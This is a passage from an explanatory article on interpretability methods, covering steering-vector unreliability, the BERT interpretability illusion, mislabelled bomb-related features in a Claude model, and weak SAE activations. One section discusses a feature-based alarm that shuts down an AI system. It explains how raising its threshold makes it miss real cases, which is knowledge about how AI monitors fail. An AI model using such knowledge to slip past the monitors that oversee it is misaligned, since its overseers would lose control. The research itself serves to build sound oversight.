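Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this on 40 datasets and two chat models. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed a trait such as willingness to be corrected. The researchers averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two answers to get a direction, called a steering vector, and added it to the model's activity at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they recorded the logit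 of the answer with the trait minus the logit of the other answer, then fitted a line to these values. A positive slope means that adding the vector moved the model towards the trait, and a negative slope means that it moved the model away. Every dataset had some questions with a negative slope, and in several datasets almost half did.

In some datasets, much of the variation depended on something trivial, namely whether the answer with the trait was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these labels when they built the vector. In other datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to free writing.

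This is heterogeneity, which means that the effect differs from one input to another. It need not involve a reversal. Every question appears at every strength, so the average slope is just

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is the slope for question i. If 60 percent of questions have a slope of 2 and 40 percent have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8. The average is correct, and it is wrong about the direction for two questions in five. Simpson's paradox would require a positive average with a negative slope in every group, which this sum can't produce. It could arise only if the mix of questions changed with the strength, for example if a researcher tested strong steering on easy questions and weak steering on hard ones.

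The research note also describes an SAE feature that mattered on average for a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". The feature was involved only when the repeated name came first in the prompt, but averaging over both name orders made it look like part of the model's general method. According to the note, the larger circuit would probably still hold up, but this had not been tested rigorously.

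Setting a feature to a fixed value can itself create opposite effects. Fixing the invented feature at 5 would lower it from 9 on X in code and raise it from 3 on X in prose. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids this by adding the same amount in every context. It also gives each feature two scores: a signed score that penalises effects in opposite directions, and an absolute score that measures only whether the effects lie along one line. A feature that pushes the output one way in code and exactly the opposite way in prose would do badly on the signed score and well on the absolute one.

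Steering more strongly doesn't solve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change at standard strengths. A much higher strength affected almost all of them, but the model's text often became incoherent or went off topic. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) looked for ways to predict unreliable steering on 36 datasets. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences that make up the vector pointed in similar directions, so a researcher can check how well they align before relying on their average.

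The research note recommends reporting the variance of an effect next to its mean. A high variance doesn't show what caused it, though, and the note warns against removing awkward examples until the variance shrinks, which comes close to choosing the data to fit the conclusion.

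## Does the pattern survive a change of dataset?

Most dashboards draw on one collection of text, so a pattern shared by all the top examples may reflect the feature or only the collection. Reweighting or splitting the collection can't show how the feature responds to texts that the collection lacks, but we can look for the top examples again in a different collection. Researchers at Google did this in 2021 with the language model BERT, and many of their interpretations did not fit the new top examples.

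### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through an unmodified copy of BERT. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora (164,246), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and online novels (198,085). BERT puts a marker at the start of each sentence, and the researchers summarized each sentence with the 768 numbers that the final layer produces at this marker. They call each of these numbers a neuron.

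On Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, the top examples described events and began with a date: talks about a football stadium in 2006, an air battle in 1940, a band's new contract in 2010. In the novels, they showed a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who had seen only the Quora list would have labelled the neuron "questions about songs" and found no evidence there against that label.

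### What the annotators saw

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers picked other neurons at random. They also made random directions, scoring each sentence by a random weighted sum of its 768 numbers. Annotators read sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten drawn at random. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained top examples. Two annotators judged whether each set had a pattern, which could be a shared topic, phrase or even length.

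| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The middle row is the most damaging because the top examples for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though a random direction has no special role in the model. The patterns were also similar in strength, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. In this setting, a convincing description doesn't show whether it describes a neuron or a random direction, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes.

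The survey also notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference between the first two rows runs from a 22-point lead for random directions to a 19-point lead for neurons, so neurons could still be somewhat more meaningful. The gap between either row and the random sentences is far too wide to be due to chance.

The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources. A neuron with a single stable meaning would ideally score 1. However, one set of ten sentences could contain several patterns, which would raise the count without any change of dataset. The 25 neuron sets were also split among the sources (5, 8, 6 and 6), so annotators did not read 25 neurons on all four. The experiment shows that meanings often change with the dataset, but gives only a rough idea of how often.

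### Why the meaning changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the datasets, the way BERT arranges sentences, and the annotators.

The four datasets occupy different regions of the space of sentence summaries, so distinct that a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. To see why this matters, write a sentence's summary x as m + u, where m is the average for its dataset and u is the sentence's difference from that average. Its score along a direction v is then

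v·x = v·m + v·u

Within one dataset, v·m is the same for every sentence, so only v·u affects the ranking. Quora questions differ mainly in what they ask about, while sentences from novels differ in what the characters do. So the same v can rank the questions by one property and the sentences from novels by an unrelated one.

If someone merges the datasets, v·m becomes important. For each neuron and each pair of datasets, the researchers compared the score ranges of the two top-ten lists. The ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the other 62 percent, every sentence in one list scored higher than every sentence in the other, so a combined top ten would have come entirely from one dataset. Adding a second corpus to a dashboard may therefore change nothing the reader sees, unless each corpus has its own list.

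The paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common, wherever in the space you start.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept keeps increasing.

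To look for the first two kinds of direction, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's value, split them into five equal groups, and counted 915 common tokens in each group. By chance, a token's frequency would rise or fall steadily across the five groups 1.7 percent of the time (2 of the 120 possible orderings). Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of neuron–token pairs had a steady trend. Only 1.9 percent had one in all four datasets, so most of these directions are dataset-level.

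Some trends even reversed. Across all pairs, 7.4 percent had a steady trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages. The trend was the same in both datasets for 5.9 percent of pairs and opposite for 1.5 percent, meaning that a token that became more common along the neuron in one dataset became rarer in the other. Between the two Wikipedia sources, 10.9 percent of pairs had a steady trend in both, and only 0.2 percent had opposite trends.

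Global directions do exist, though. About 1.6 percent of pairs had the same trend in all four datasets, compared with the 0.06 percent expected if trends were unrelated across datasets. The tokens with the most consistent trends were quotation marks and words like "can", "is" and "was", which suggests global directions have more to do with grammar and style than with topics like songs.

A local concept can produce a pattern even if no direction encodes it. If the sentences furthest along v happen to belong to one cluster, they will share a topic that v doesn't track. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar a direction's top ten sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. They then scored the overlap between the two sets of similarities from 0 to 1. Top tens with a pattern averaged 0.026 and those without one averaged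 0.010 (p = 0.0004). The researchers conclude that the patterns come primarily from local clusters, which seems too strong. Top tens with a pattern did score higher, as they predicted, but both averages are close to zero, and the difference was not significant at the usual 5 percent level in either Wikipedia source.

A few odd sentences also turned up again and again. On Quora, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten of 56 neurons. The illusion remained after removing these outliers. Annotators also varied, from 0.56 patterns per direction for the most cautious to 1.6 for the most generous.

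The paper recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets before believing it. Its evidence is strongest for representations of whole sentences in BERT's last layer. The researchers examined two earlier layers only informally and suggested repeating the work on individual tokens, which most dashboards now display.

### Features that seemed to be about making bombs

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a set of informal research notes, describes a more recent case involving learned features in a Claude model. It follows up a study of how the model refuses to explain bomb-making. The researchers had labelled the features using dashboards built from an internal dataset, but published dashboards built from an open-source one. On the published dashboards, a few features seemed to be specifically about making bombs. The researchers thought this was misleading, so they wrote more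 varied prompts and measured one feature's activation on them as a percentage of its highest value on the published dashboard.

| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bombayrocks" | 114.9% |
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 113.5% |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6% |
| A fire emoji and a bomb emoji | 96.3% |
| Python code that defines a class called "Bomb" | 90.2% |
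| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |
| The name of a code file, then "bomb" | 88.8% |

Three harmless prompts activated the feature more strongly than the direct request or anything on its public page. The strongest contained the word "Bombay" but wasn't about bombs, so the feature may have been responding to the word's first four letters. "The word or symbol for a bomb, in any context" would be a much better label than "making bombs".

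The second feature, which responds to harmful requests, was harder to correct. No short prompt the researchers tried reached the level of the top public examples. Two prompts that resemble searches for forbidden files, one for a PDF of *The Anarchist Cookbook* and one for a text file about making a bomb, reached 88.5 percent of the public maximum. "How do I make a bomb?" reached 78.8 percent, a question about the contents of *The Anarchist Cookbook* 78.2 percent, a mention of advice on planning attacks 70.3 percent and a question about chemical weapons 67.6 percent. The researchers exceeded the public maximum, at 110.3 percent, only with a request to search online for a violent political group, the *Cookbook* and bomb-building together.

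These numbers support a broader label, such as "requests for dangerous material", but they don't show exactly what it should cover. Changing "How do I make a bomb?" to "How to make a bomb" lowered the activation from 78.8 to 68.2 percent, so a small change in wording affected it about as much as most of the changes in topic did. The prompts, which the researchers chose by hand, are enough to prove that the public label was too narrow, but they can't show what share of the feature's activity that label misses. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

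### Three reasons for a wrong label

A label that fails on new text may have failed for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

The dataset may lack the inputs that would have corrected the label. In *FADE*, the paper that introduced MaxAct*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a feature for new lines whose trigger they had removed when they cleaned the dataset. Even a careful reader could not have found the right explanation in the remaining text. Public dashboards often have such gaps because companies don't release their training data. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes a notice on OpenAI's feature viewer stating that it shows activations on the Pile, a public collection, instead of OpenAI's internal training data. The viewer's version of the Pile leaves out several parts, including film subtitles and two collections of books.

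Even a suitable collection may be too small. One of Neuronpedia's dashboards for a Llama model uses 24,576 passages from a single dataset. If a certain kind of text makes up one passage in 100,000, a random sample of that size has a 78 percent chance of containing none of it. The solution is to search more text or write text to test the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) includes cases where texts based on a corrected explanation activated a feature more strongly than any example on the feature's dashboard.

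The dataset may contain an accidental correlation. If nearly every text with the word "bomb" is a request for instructions, the top examples can't show whether the feature responds to the word or to the request. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent cloudy lungs but responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. Unlike a correlation created by selecting the top examples (Berkson's paradox), this kind is present in the whole dataset, so neither sampling weaker activations nor adding more data from the same source will remove it. A researcher needs texts or images that have one property without the other.

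Third, the feature may have several meanings, with each dataset bringing out a different one. Willison noticed a feature in OpenAI's viewer that seemed to respond to three unrelated things: approval from God, patients telling a doctor which medicines they take, and reports sent to the Admiralty. The top examples could all be of the first kind in a religious dataset, the second in a medical one and the third in a naval one. Each label would then be correct but incomplete, and the remedy is to combine them or find a more general description that covers all three.

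A neuron can get different labels from different datasets, but this doesn't necessarily mean it has several meanings. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons in a scene-recognition model twice, using two image datasets and a method that picks the labelled concept that best matches each neuron's activity. They judged that 60 of the neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table neuron with one dataset and a horse neuron with the other. In a supplementary analysis of 69 neurons whose labels differed, only 7 responded strongly to both concepts, so having two meanings was rarely the explanation, at least for these neurons. The datasets differed in content, with dogs appearing in 12 percent of images in one and 0.5 percent in the other.

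Resampling one dataset does not replace testing on a second. Yan and colleagues draw 100 random samples, with replacement, from one image dataset, label each neuron on every sample, and report how often each label comes up. This reveals labels that depend on a handful of images. Their guarantees assume that the images are a random sample from the population of interest, so a gap or an accidental correlation in that population will appear in all 100 samples. For example, neuron 221 would probably still have been labeled a song neuron in every resample of Quora.

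### Do SAE features suffer less?

SAE features should be more robust than BERT's neurons because they can stay at zero. A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so every dataset produces a top ten, even if it contains nothing relevant. When an SAE feature has no activating examples, the reader can at least see that the dataset is unsuitable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 candidate features from an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and ran 10,000 short sequences from each of four corpora through the model. Of these features, 258 were active at least once on the Pile, compared with 215 on Wikipedia.

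Changing the dataset gives only partial protection, because a few weak activations are enough to fill a list of top examples. A reader can catch some of these weak lists by comparing the feature's highest activation in different datasets, as Anthropic did with its percentages. If the maximum on Wikipedia is a tenth of the maximum on code, the Wikipedia examples are poor evidence for what the feature mainly represents.

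SAEs also depend on data in a way that neurons don't, because researchers choose the text that an SAE is trained on. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the same small chat model, one trained on the Pile and the other on chat conversations, to see how each represents refusal. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that features varied more between training runs when SAEs were trained on text unlike the model's own training data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) find in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that new kinds of text can shift the model's activity away from the directions that an SAE learned. In such cases, a second dataset may reveal problems with the feature itself as well as with its label.

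There is little direct evidence on whether SAE explanations hold up when the corpus changes. Puri and colleagues found SAE features harder to describe than neurons, but they used the Pile both to write the descriptions and to test them. van der Ben and colleagues come closest, with a study of how explanation scores vary that used four corpora (the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code). They found that the ten highest-scoring features on the Pile overlapped with the ten on C4 less than chance would predict. The wording of the explanations stayed similar across their experiments by two automatic measures, which is mildly encouraging, but two descriptions can score as similar on such measures even when they disagree about what activates the feature.

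Nobody seems to have repeated the BERT experiment on SAE features. This would require collecting top activating examples for the same features from several corpora, having annotators interpret them without knowing which come from random directions, and counting how many features keep their meaning. The Anthropic case shows that learned features can mislead in the same way as BERT's neurons, but not how often they do.

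## Do weaker activations mean the same thing as strong ones?

A label can also fail within the dataset it came from, if it fits a feature's strong activations but not its weak ones. In 2024, Anthropic tested four features from Claude 3 Sonnet and found that their labels fit less well as the activations weakened. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because weak activations are very common but each has less effect on the model than a strong one.

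### How Anthropic rated four features

A short program can detect Arabic letters but not a discussion of brain science, so in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, as the judge. They drew about 1,000 activations of each feature from the text used to train the SAE. Opus compared each passage with the feature's description and scored it on a rubric that ran from irrelevant to a clean match. The researchers then plotted how often each score occurred at each activation strength, and checked some of the ratings by hand.

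The four features were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For all four, Opus rated the text that activated the feature strongly as highly consistent with its description. The strongest activations of the bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The transit feature responded strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to assembly instructions about which holes to put particular parts through.

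Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the decline, and these have different consequences for the label:

- The model may use activation strength to express confidence that a concept is present. The label would then be right, and weak activations would be doubtful cases.
- The feature may respond most to central examples of a concept and less to related ideas. The label would then be too narrow, as "Golden Gate Bridge" may be for a feature that also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.
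- The SAE may have failed to separate two features, or other features may be interfering with this one. Some weak activations would then have nothing to do with the concept.
- The label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low activations.

The researchers chose these four features because their descriptions are simple enough for a model to judge reliably, so the ratings don't show how quickly the fit declines as activation weakens for a typical feature. They also applied the rubric to randomly chosen features and found them significantly more specific than neurons, but a feature can be more specific than a neuron and still have a poor label.

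### Two ways to average the fit

To turn such ratings into a single figure, a researcher has to decide how much each activation should count. Suppose that a feature's firings fall into three bands:

| Band | Share of firings | Mean activation | Firings that fit | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1% | 10 | 100% | 6% |
| Middle | 19% | 4 | 60% | 46% |
| Weakest | 80% | 1 | 20% | 48% |

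If every firing counts equally, the specificity is

0.01 · 1 + 0.19 · 0.6 + 0.80 · 0.2 = 0.284

or 28 percent. A list of top examples would come entirely from the first band and suggest 100 percent. Averaging the three bands equally would give 60 percent, which is also far too high.

If each firing counts in proportion to its activation, the share that fits is

(0.01 · 10 · 1 + 0.19 · 4 · 0.6 + 0.80 · 1 · 0.2) / (0.01 · 10 + 0.19 · 4 + 0.80 · 1) = 0.716 / 1.66

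or 43 percent, assuming that fitting and non-fitting firings have the same mean activation within each band. The strongest firings count ten times as much as the weakest here, but they are so rare that they still supply only 6 percent of the total.

If a researcher rated 50 random firings from each band, the standard error of the 28 percent estimate would be about 4.7 percentage points, and nearly all of it would come from the weakest band. Extra ratings are therefore most useful there, but a dashboard that shows mainly top examples directs readers to the band that matters least for this estimate.

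The 28 percent is the chance that the concept is present when the feature fires at all, and the 43 percent is the share of the feature's total activity that the label accounts for. Neither average measures the feature's effect on the model's output, which isn't necessarily proportional to the feature's activation.

### Whether weak activations matter

Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, so they were not very worried when these received low ratings. They had found that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error, and they argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

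Robert AIZI (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, drew a less favourable conclusion from the same chart. By Opus's ratings, the median text on which the bridge feature fires is irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge. AIZI estimated by eye that the label fits less than 10 percent of the activations, and compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid".

Both descriptions of the chart can be correct. They differ over what the label is for. Someone who wants to steer the model can set the feature to a very high value, as Anthropic did when it fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. AIZI's example of a use that would fail is an alarm that shuts down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature fires too much. Such an alarm would go off on text without any code errors, and raising its threshold would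 make it miss real ones. The invented feature shows how severe this trade-off can be:

| Firings that count | Specificity | Fitting firings kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 100% |
| Strongest 20% | 62% | 44% |
| Strongest 1% | 100% | 4% |

Ignoring the weakest band more than doubles the feature's specificity, but it also cuts sensitivity by more than half because most of the firings that fit are in that band. Weak activations can therefore be individually unreliable and still include most of the cases a monitor should catch.

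A commenter on the post who had worked with AIZI took a position between the two. The commenter thought activation strength matters, since removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, and proposed the activation-weighted share as a better measure. But the commenter also thought poorly understood weak activations are a problem for anyone studying circuits, which are groups of features that work together. Suppose a later feature adds up the bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment. A researcher who understands only the bridge feature's strong activations can explain the later feature when the bridge feature is strongly active, but not when the later feature's value comes from two weak inputs.

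Many weak activations can together have as much effect as a strong one, depending on how much they cancel out. Suppose that one feature is active at 10 and a hundred others at 1, and that a later neuron gives them all weights of the same size. If the signs of the hundred weights are random, the weak features' combined effect will typically be about as large as the strong feature's. If the signs all agree, it will be ten times as large. Treating weak activations as noise is only safe if they are few enough, or cancel well enough, for their sum to stay small. Templeton and colleagues report an average of fewer than 300 active features per token, so many of them could be weak.

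The evidence from rounding is weaker than it seems, because reconstruction error depends roughly on the square of an activation. If every firing of the invented feature were at its band's mean, the weakest band would account for 80 percent of the firings and 48 percent of the total activation, but only 17 percent of the squared activation. Rounding that band to zero would therefore add little reconstruction error, even though later layers could still use those values.

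The commenter mentioned one result that is weak evidence for the opposite view. If weak activations of the code-error feature served other computations, removing the feature should damage them. But when Anthropic suppressed the feature on code that contained a bug, the model predicted what the code would have produced without the bug. The commenter called this an ablation, which means setting a feature to zero, but Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at a large negative value. We can't learn much about what the feature's weak positive values normally do from a few striking outputs under such a strong intervention.

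AIZI suggested that it might help to treat a feature as active only above about 50 percent of its maximum, which would hide the noisy activations from a reader. How much of the model's activity would stay visible depends on how many tokens have any feature above that level, which AIZI asked Anthropic to measure.

### Removing the difference between weak and strong

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to eliminate weak activations. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a model component's output from its input. One ordinary transcoder feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, fired in documentation of Python code in its top seven deciles and in a wider range of text unrelated to code in the lower three. Each decile holds a tenth of a feature's firings, so a label about Python documentation would fit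 roughly 70 percent of them, a much larger share than in the invented example.

The researchers then trained binary transcoders, in which every activation is either 0 or 1. The features' average explanation score rose, but the model's predictions got worse when a binary transcoder replaced the original component. The binary transcoders also had more features that fired extremely often and were hard to interpret. In one layer, the most frequent feature fired on over half of all tokens, whereas no feature in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10 percent. When the researchers weighted each feature's score by how often it fired, the ordinary features scored slightly higher.

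Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information normally stored in weak activations moved into these frequent features. If so, at least some weak activations carry information the model uses. The experiment doesn't prove this, because making activations binary also erases the differences between strong ones, which could explain the worse predictions. The result may also depend on the model. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary features still scored higher after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one measure and 0.70 against 0.67 on another.

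The same researchers sorted the features of one binary transcoder by explanation score, divided them into groups with about the same number of firings, and set each group to zero in turn. Almost every group had nearly the same effect on the model's prediction error, and only two groups with very high scores stood out. So activity that is hard to explain may still matter. But this test removed whole features, and each feature in a binary transcoder always fires at the same strength. A direct test would use features whose activations vary in strength, set only the weak activations to zero, and compare the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from removing strong activations that add up to the same total.

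### A bias that the top images didn't show

Activations below the top can also reveal something that strong ones don't. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* demonstrates this with an image classifier deliberately trained to have a bias. The training images came from DSprites, a collection of small pictures of white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. Squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the main demonstration, about 60 percent of the images followed this rule.

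The researchers ranked images by the classifier's score for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no sign that position mattered. They then picked six at random from those with scores near zero. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. These images suggested that the classifier treated being on the left as evidence for a square.

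A simple additive score would produce this pattern. If shape and size affect the score much more than position does, the top images will have the most favourable shape and size, wherever the shape appears. When the score is near zero, the evidence for and against "square" roughly cancels, so this range includes other shapes whose scores are raised by being on the left and squares whose scores are lowered by being elsewhere. Selecting from the middle is still selecting by activation, so it can exaggerate the opposition between shape and position, just as selection exaggerated the opposition between prices and animals. Six images suggest that position matters, but they are too few to show how much.

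To test whether such images are useful, the researchers turned to two sets of photographs. In Waterbirds, 95 percent of the training images show land birds against land or water birds against water, so a classifier can often guess the bird from the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blonde hair, and only 1 percent of the training images show blonde men. For each dataset, the researchers followed the same steps:

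1. Rank the training images by the score for a class and keep those near zero.
2. Remove images whose labels appear to be wrong, with the help of a model that answers questions about images.
3. Group the rest by how similar the classifier's internal representations of them are, and look at the groups to find out what they share.
4. Retrain the classifier's last layer on a balanced selection from these groups.

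In CelebA, one group showed people with hair between brown and blonde, and another contained unusual images, such as badly lit ones. The third group, which exposed the bias, showed blonde people with short hair or other features that the classifier associated with men. When the researchers grouped all the images instead of only the middle ones, they found no meaningful groups that reflected the bias.

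They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and misleading property the classifier handles worst:

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

The method made large gains on the worst groups without needing labels for background or gender, but it lowered the average, by 4.5 points on CelebA. GEORGE, an earlier method that also needs no such labels but groups all the images, reached 76.2 percent on the worst group in Waterbirds and 53.7 percent in CelebA. GEORGE also retrains the classifier differently, so the choice of images may not explain the whole difference in results.

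These results don't carry over directly to SAE features. The researchers studied output neurons, which have known intended meanings and can have negative scores, so a score near zero means the classification is uncertain. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most text, and a moderate activation doesn't necessarily mean uncertainty. The researchers leave a similar study of hidden layers to future work.

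### Explanations written from the whole range

If weak activations sometimes carry information and are sometimes noise, showing them to an explainer model could either improve its explanation or spoil it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found both effects in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They had Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, explain each of more than 500 SAE features from 40 short passages. The passages came from the top activations, from a random sample of all activations, or equally from every activation decile. They then tested whether a language model could use the explanation to tell 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each decile, from 100 that didn't.

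| Source of the passages | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Every decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The columns show median scores on three versions of the test. Explanations assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on all three. The choice of examples made a modest difference for the typical feature. Sampling the whole range raised the median by two to four points on the first two versions, and top activations scored highest on the third.

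The explanations made different mistakes, however. Those based on top activations were shorter, more specific, and better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the feature. But they missed more of the passages that activated it weakly, and their accuracy fell faster towards the lower deciles. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only the strongest activations would not have revealed this weakness.

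For one feature, the top passages all contained the word "buffer", and the explainer described something that separates or protects. A random sample also included Civil War buffs, the footballer Buffon, a council that "rebuffs" requests, and Buffy the vampire slayer. The explanation based on this sample included buffers, buffs and Buffy. It scored 0.95 for fuzzing and 0.93 for detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the explanation based on the top passages. The other activations suggest that the feature responds to the letters "buff" rather than the idea of protection, though neither explanation quite describes this pattern.

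Another feature's top passages were about food, often leftovers, and the explanation based on them scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When the explainer was given a random sample of the same feature's activations, it produced a vague description of words that come before or after prepositions and articles. That explanation scored 0.57 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, barely better than an unrelated feature's explanation.

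## Does the feature track the concept its examples share?

A feature whose top examples are all harmful requests may still have low sensitivity, missing half of all harmful requests, or low specificity, firing on any sentence that begins "How do I make". In the second case, it responds to words that merely tend to accompany the concept. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs more kinds of text than a dashboard shows:

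| | Usual words present | Usual words absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | Most examples on a dashboard | A good feature fires |
| **Concept absent** | A good feature is inactive | Most text in the dataset |

### Writing new examples

To measure sensitivity without a program that recognises the concept, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write the test passages. They followed four steps for each feature:

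1. Search 2 million tokens of text for 15 passages that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each passage has ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
2. Show the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for new passages that keep what the examples share and vary in the ways the examples vary.
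3. Run ten of the new passages through the model under study.
4. Record the share that activate the feature. This is its sensitivity score.

The researchers don't give GPT-4.1-mini an explanation of the feature. When they tried adding one, fewer of the new passages activated the feature, and they suspect that the automatic explanations were too general. *SAEExplainer* has an example of this problem. Neuronpedia's explanation of one feature was web development instructions, and texts written from that explanation didn't activate the feature at all. Texts written from a narrower explanation, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. If a test starts from an explanation, a mistake in the explanation can therefore look like a problem with the feature.

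The main study used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They kept a feature only if it had 15 passages and at least 90 percent of these activated it after being cut short.

Most features had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 with an automatic explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Across all features, the correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24, so a good explanation score is a weak predictor of how often a feature fails to activate on its concept.

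A score based on ten passages is noisy, but noise alone can't explain these results. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.86, roughly the average for SAEs of this size, and the ten passages were independent, about 10 of the 1,347 features would score 0.5 or less by chance, and almost none would score 0.2 or less. The passages aren't fully independent, though, because GPT-4.1-mini writes all ten in one reply. If it misidentifies the concept the examples share, all ten may fail.

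### What a miss can mean

To check whether the generated passages were badly written, annotators compared 102 passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each passage came from. At least one of the paper's authors was an annotator. They rated 79 percent of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of 24 passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 22 points lower for the generated passages to 14 points higher. Bad writing could therefore explain some of the failures to activate the feature, but not most of them.

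Two passages can also look alike to a person but differ in a way that affects the model. In another case from *SAEExplainer*, the original explanation was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A writer who made a similar mistake would write passages that lack the real trigger, and an annotator might not notice.

Missing context is another possible cause. In about 30 percent of the generated passages, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have activated the feature, and these passages more often failed to activate it. Eight features had an explanation score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. Tian and colleagues think three of them may have scored zero because passages opened with the target word or phrase. Researchers could settle such a case by changing an activating passage into a failed one a few words at a time and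 seeing which edit turns the feature off.

A high score is also limited evidence that a feature tracks the concept. The new passages mostly resemble strongly activating examples, so they barely test borderline cases. They also tend to keep the examples' usual words. For example, the prompt includes a feature that fires on "resource" in programming text, and the new passages contain the same word. A feature that fired on that word regardless of topic would easily score high, as would a feature that fired on everything.

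Larger SAEs had less sensitive features. Among 29 SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The researchers still found the decline after adjusting for how often features fire, and they found it in seven SAE designs on two models. Their filter removed 51 percent of features from the smaller SAEs and 79 percent from the larger ones. If the removed features were also less sensitive, the true decline is steeper.

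### When a specific feature replaces a general one

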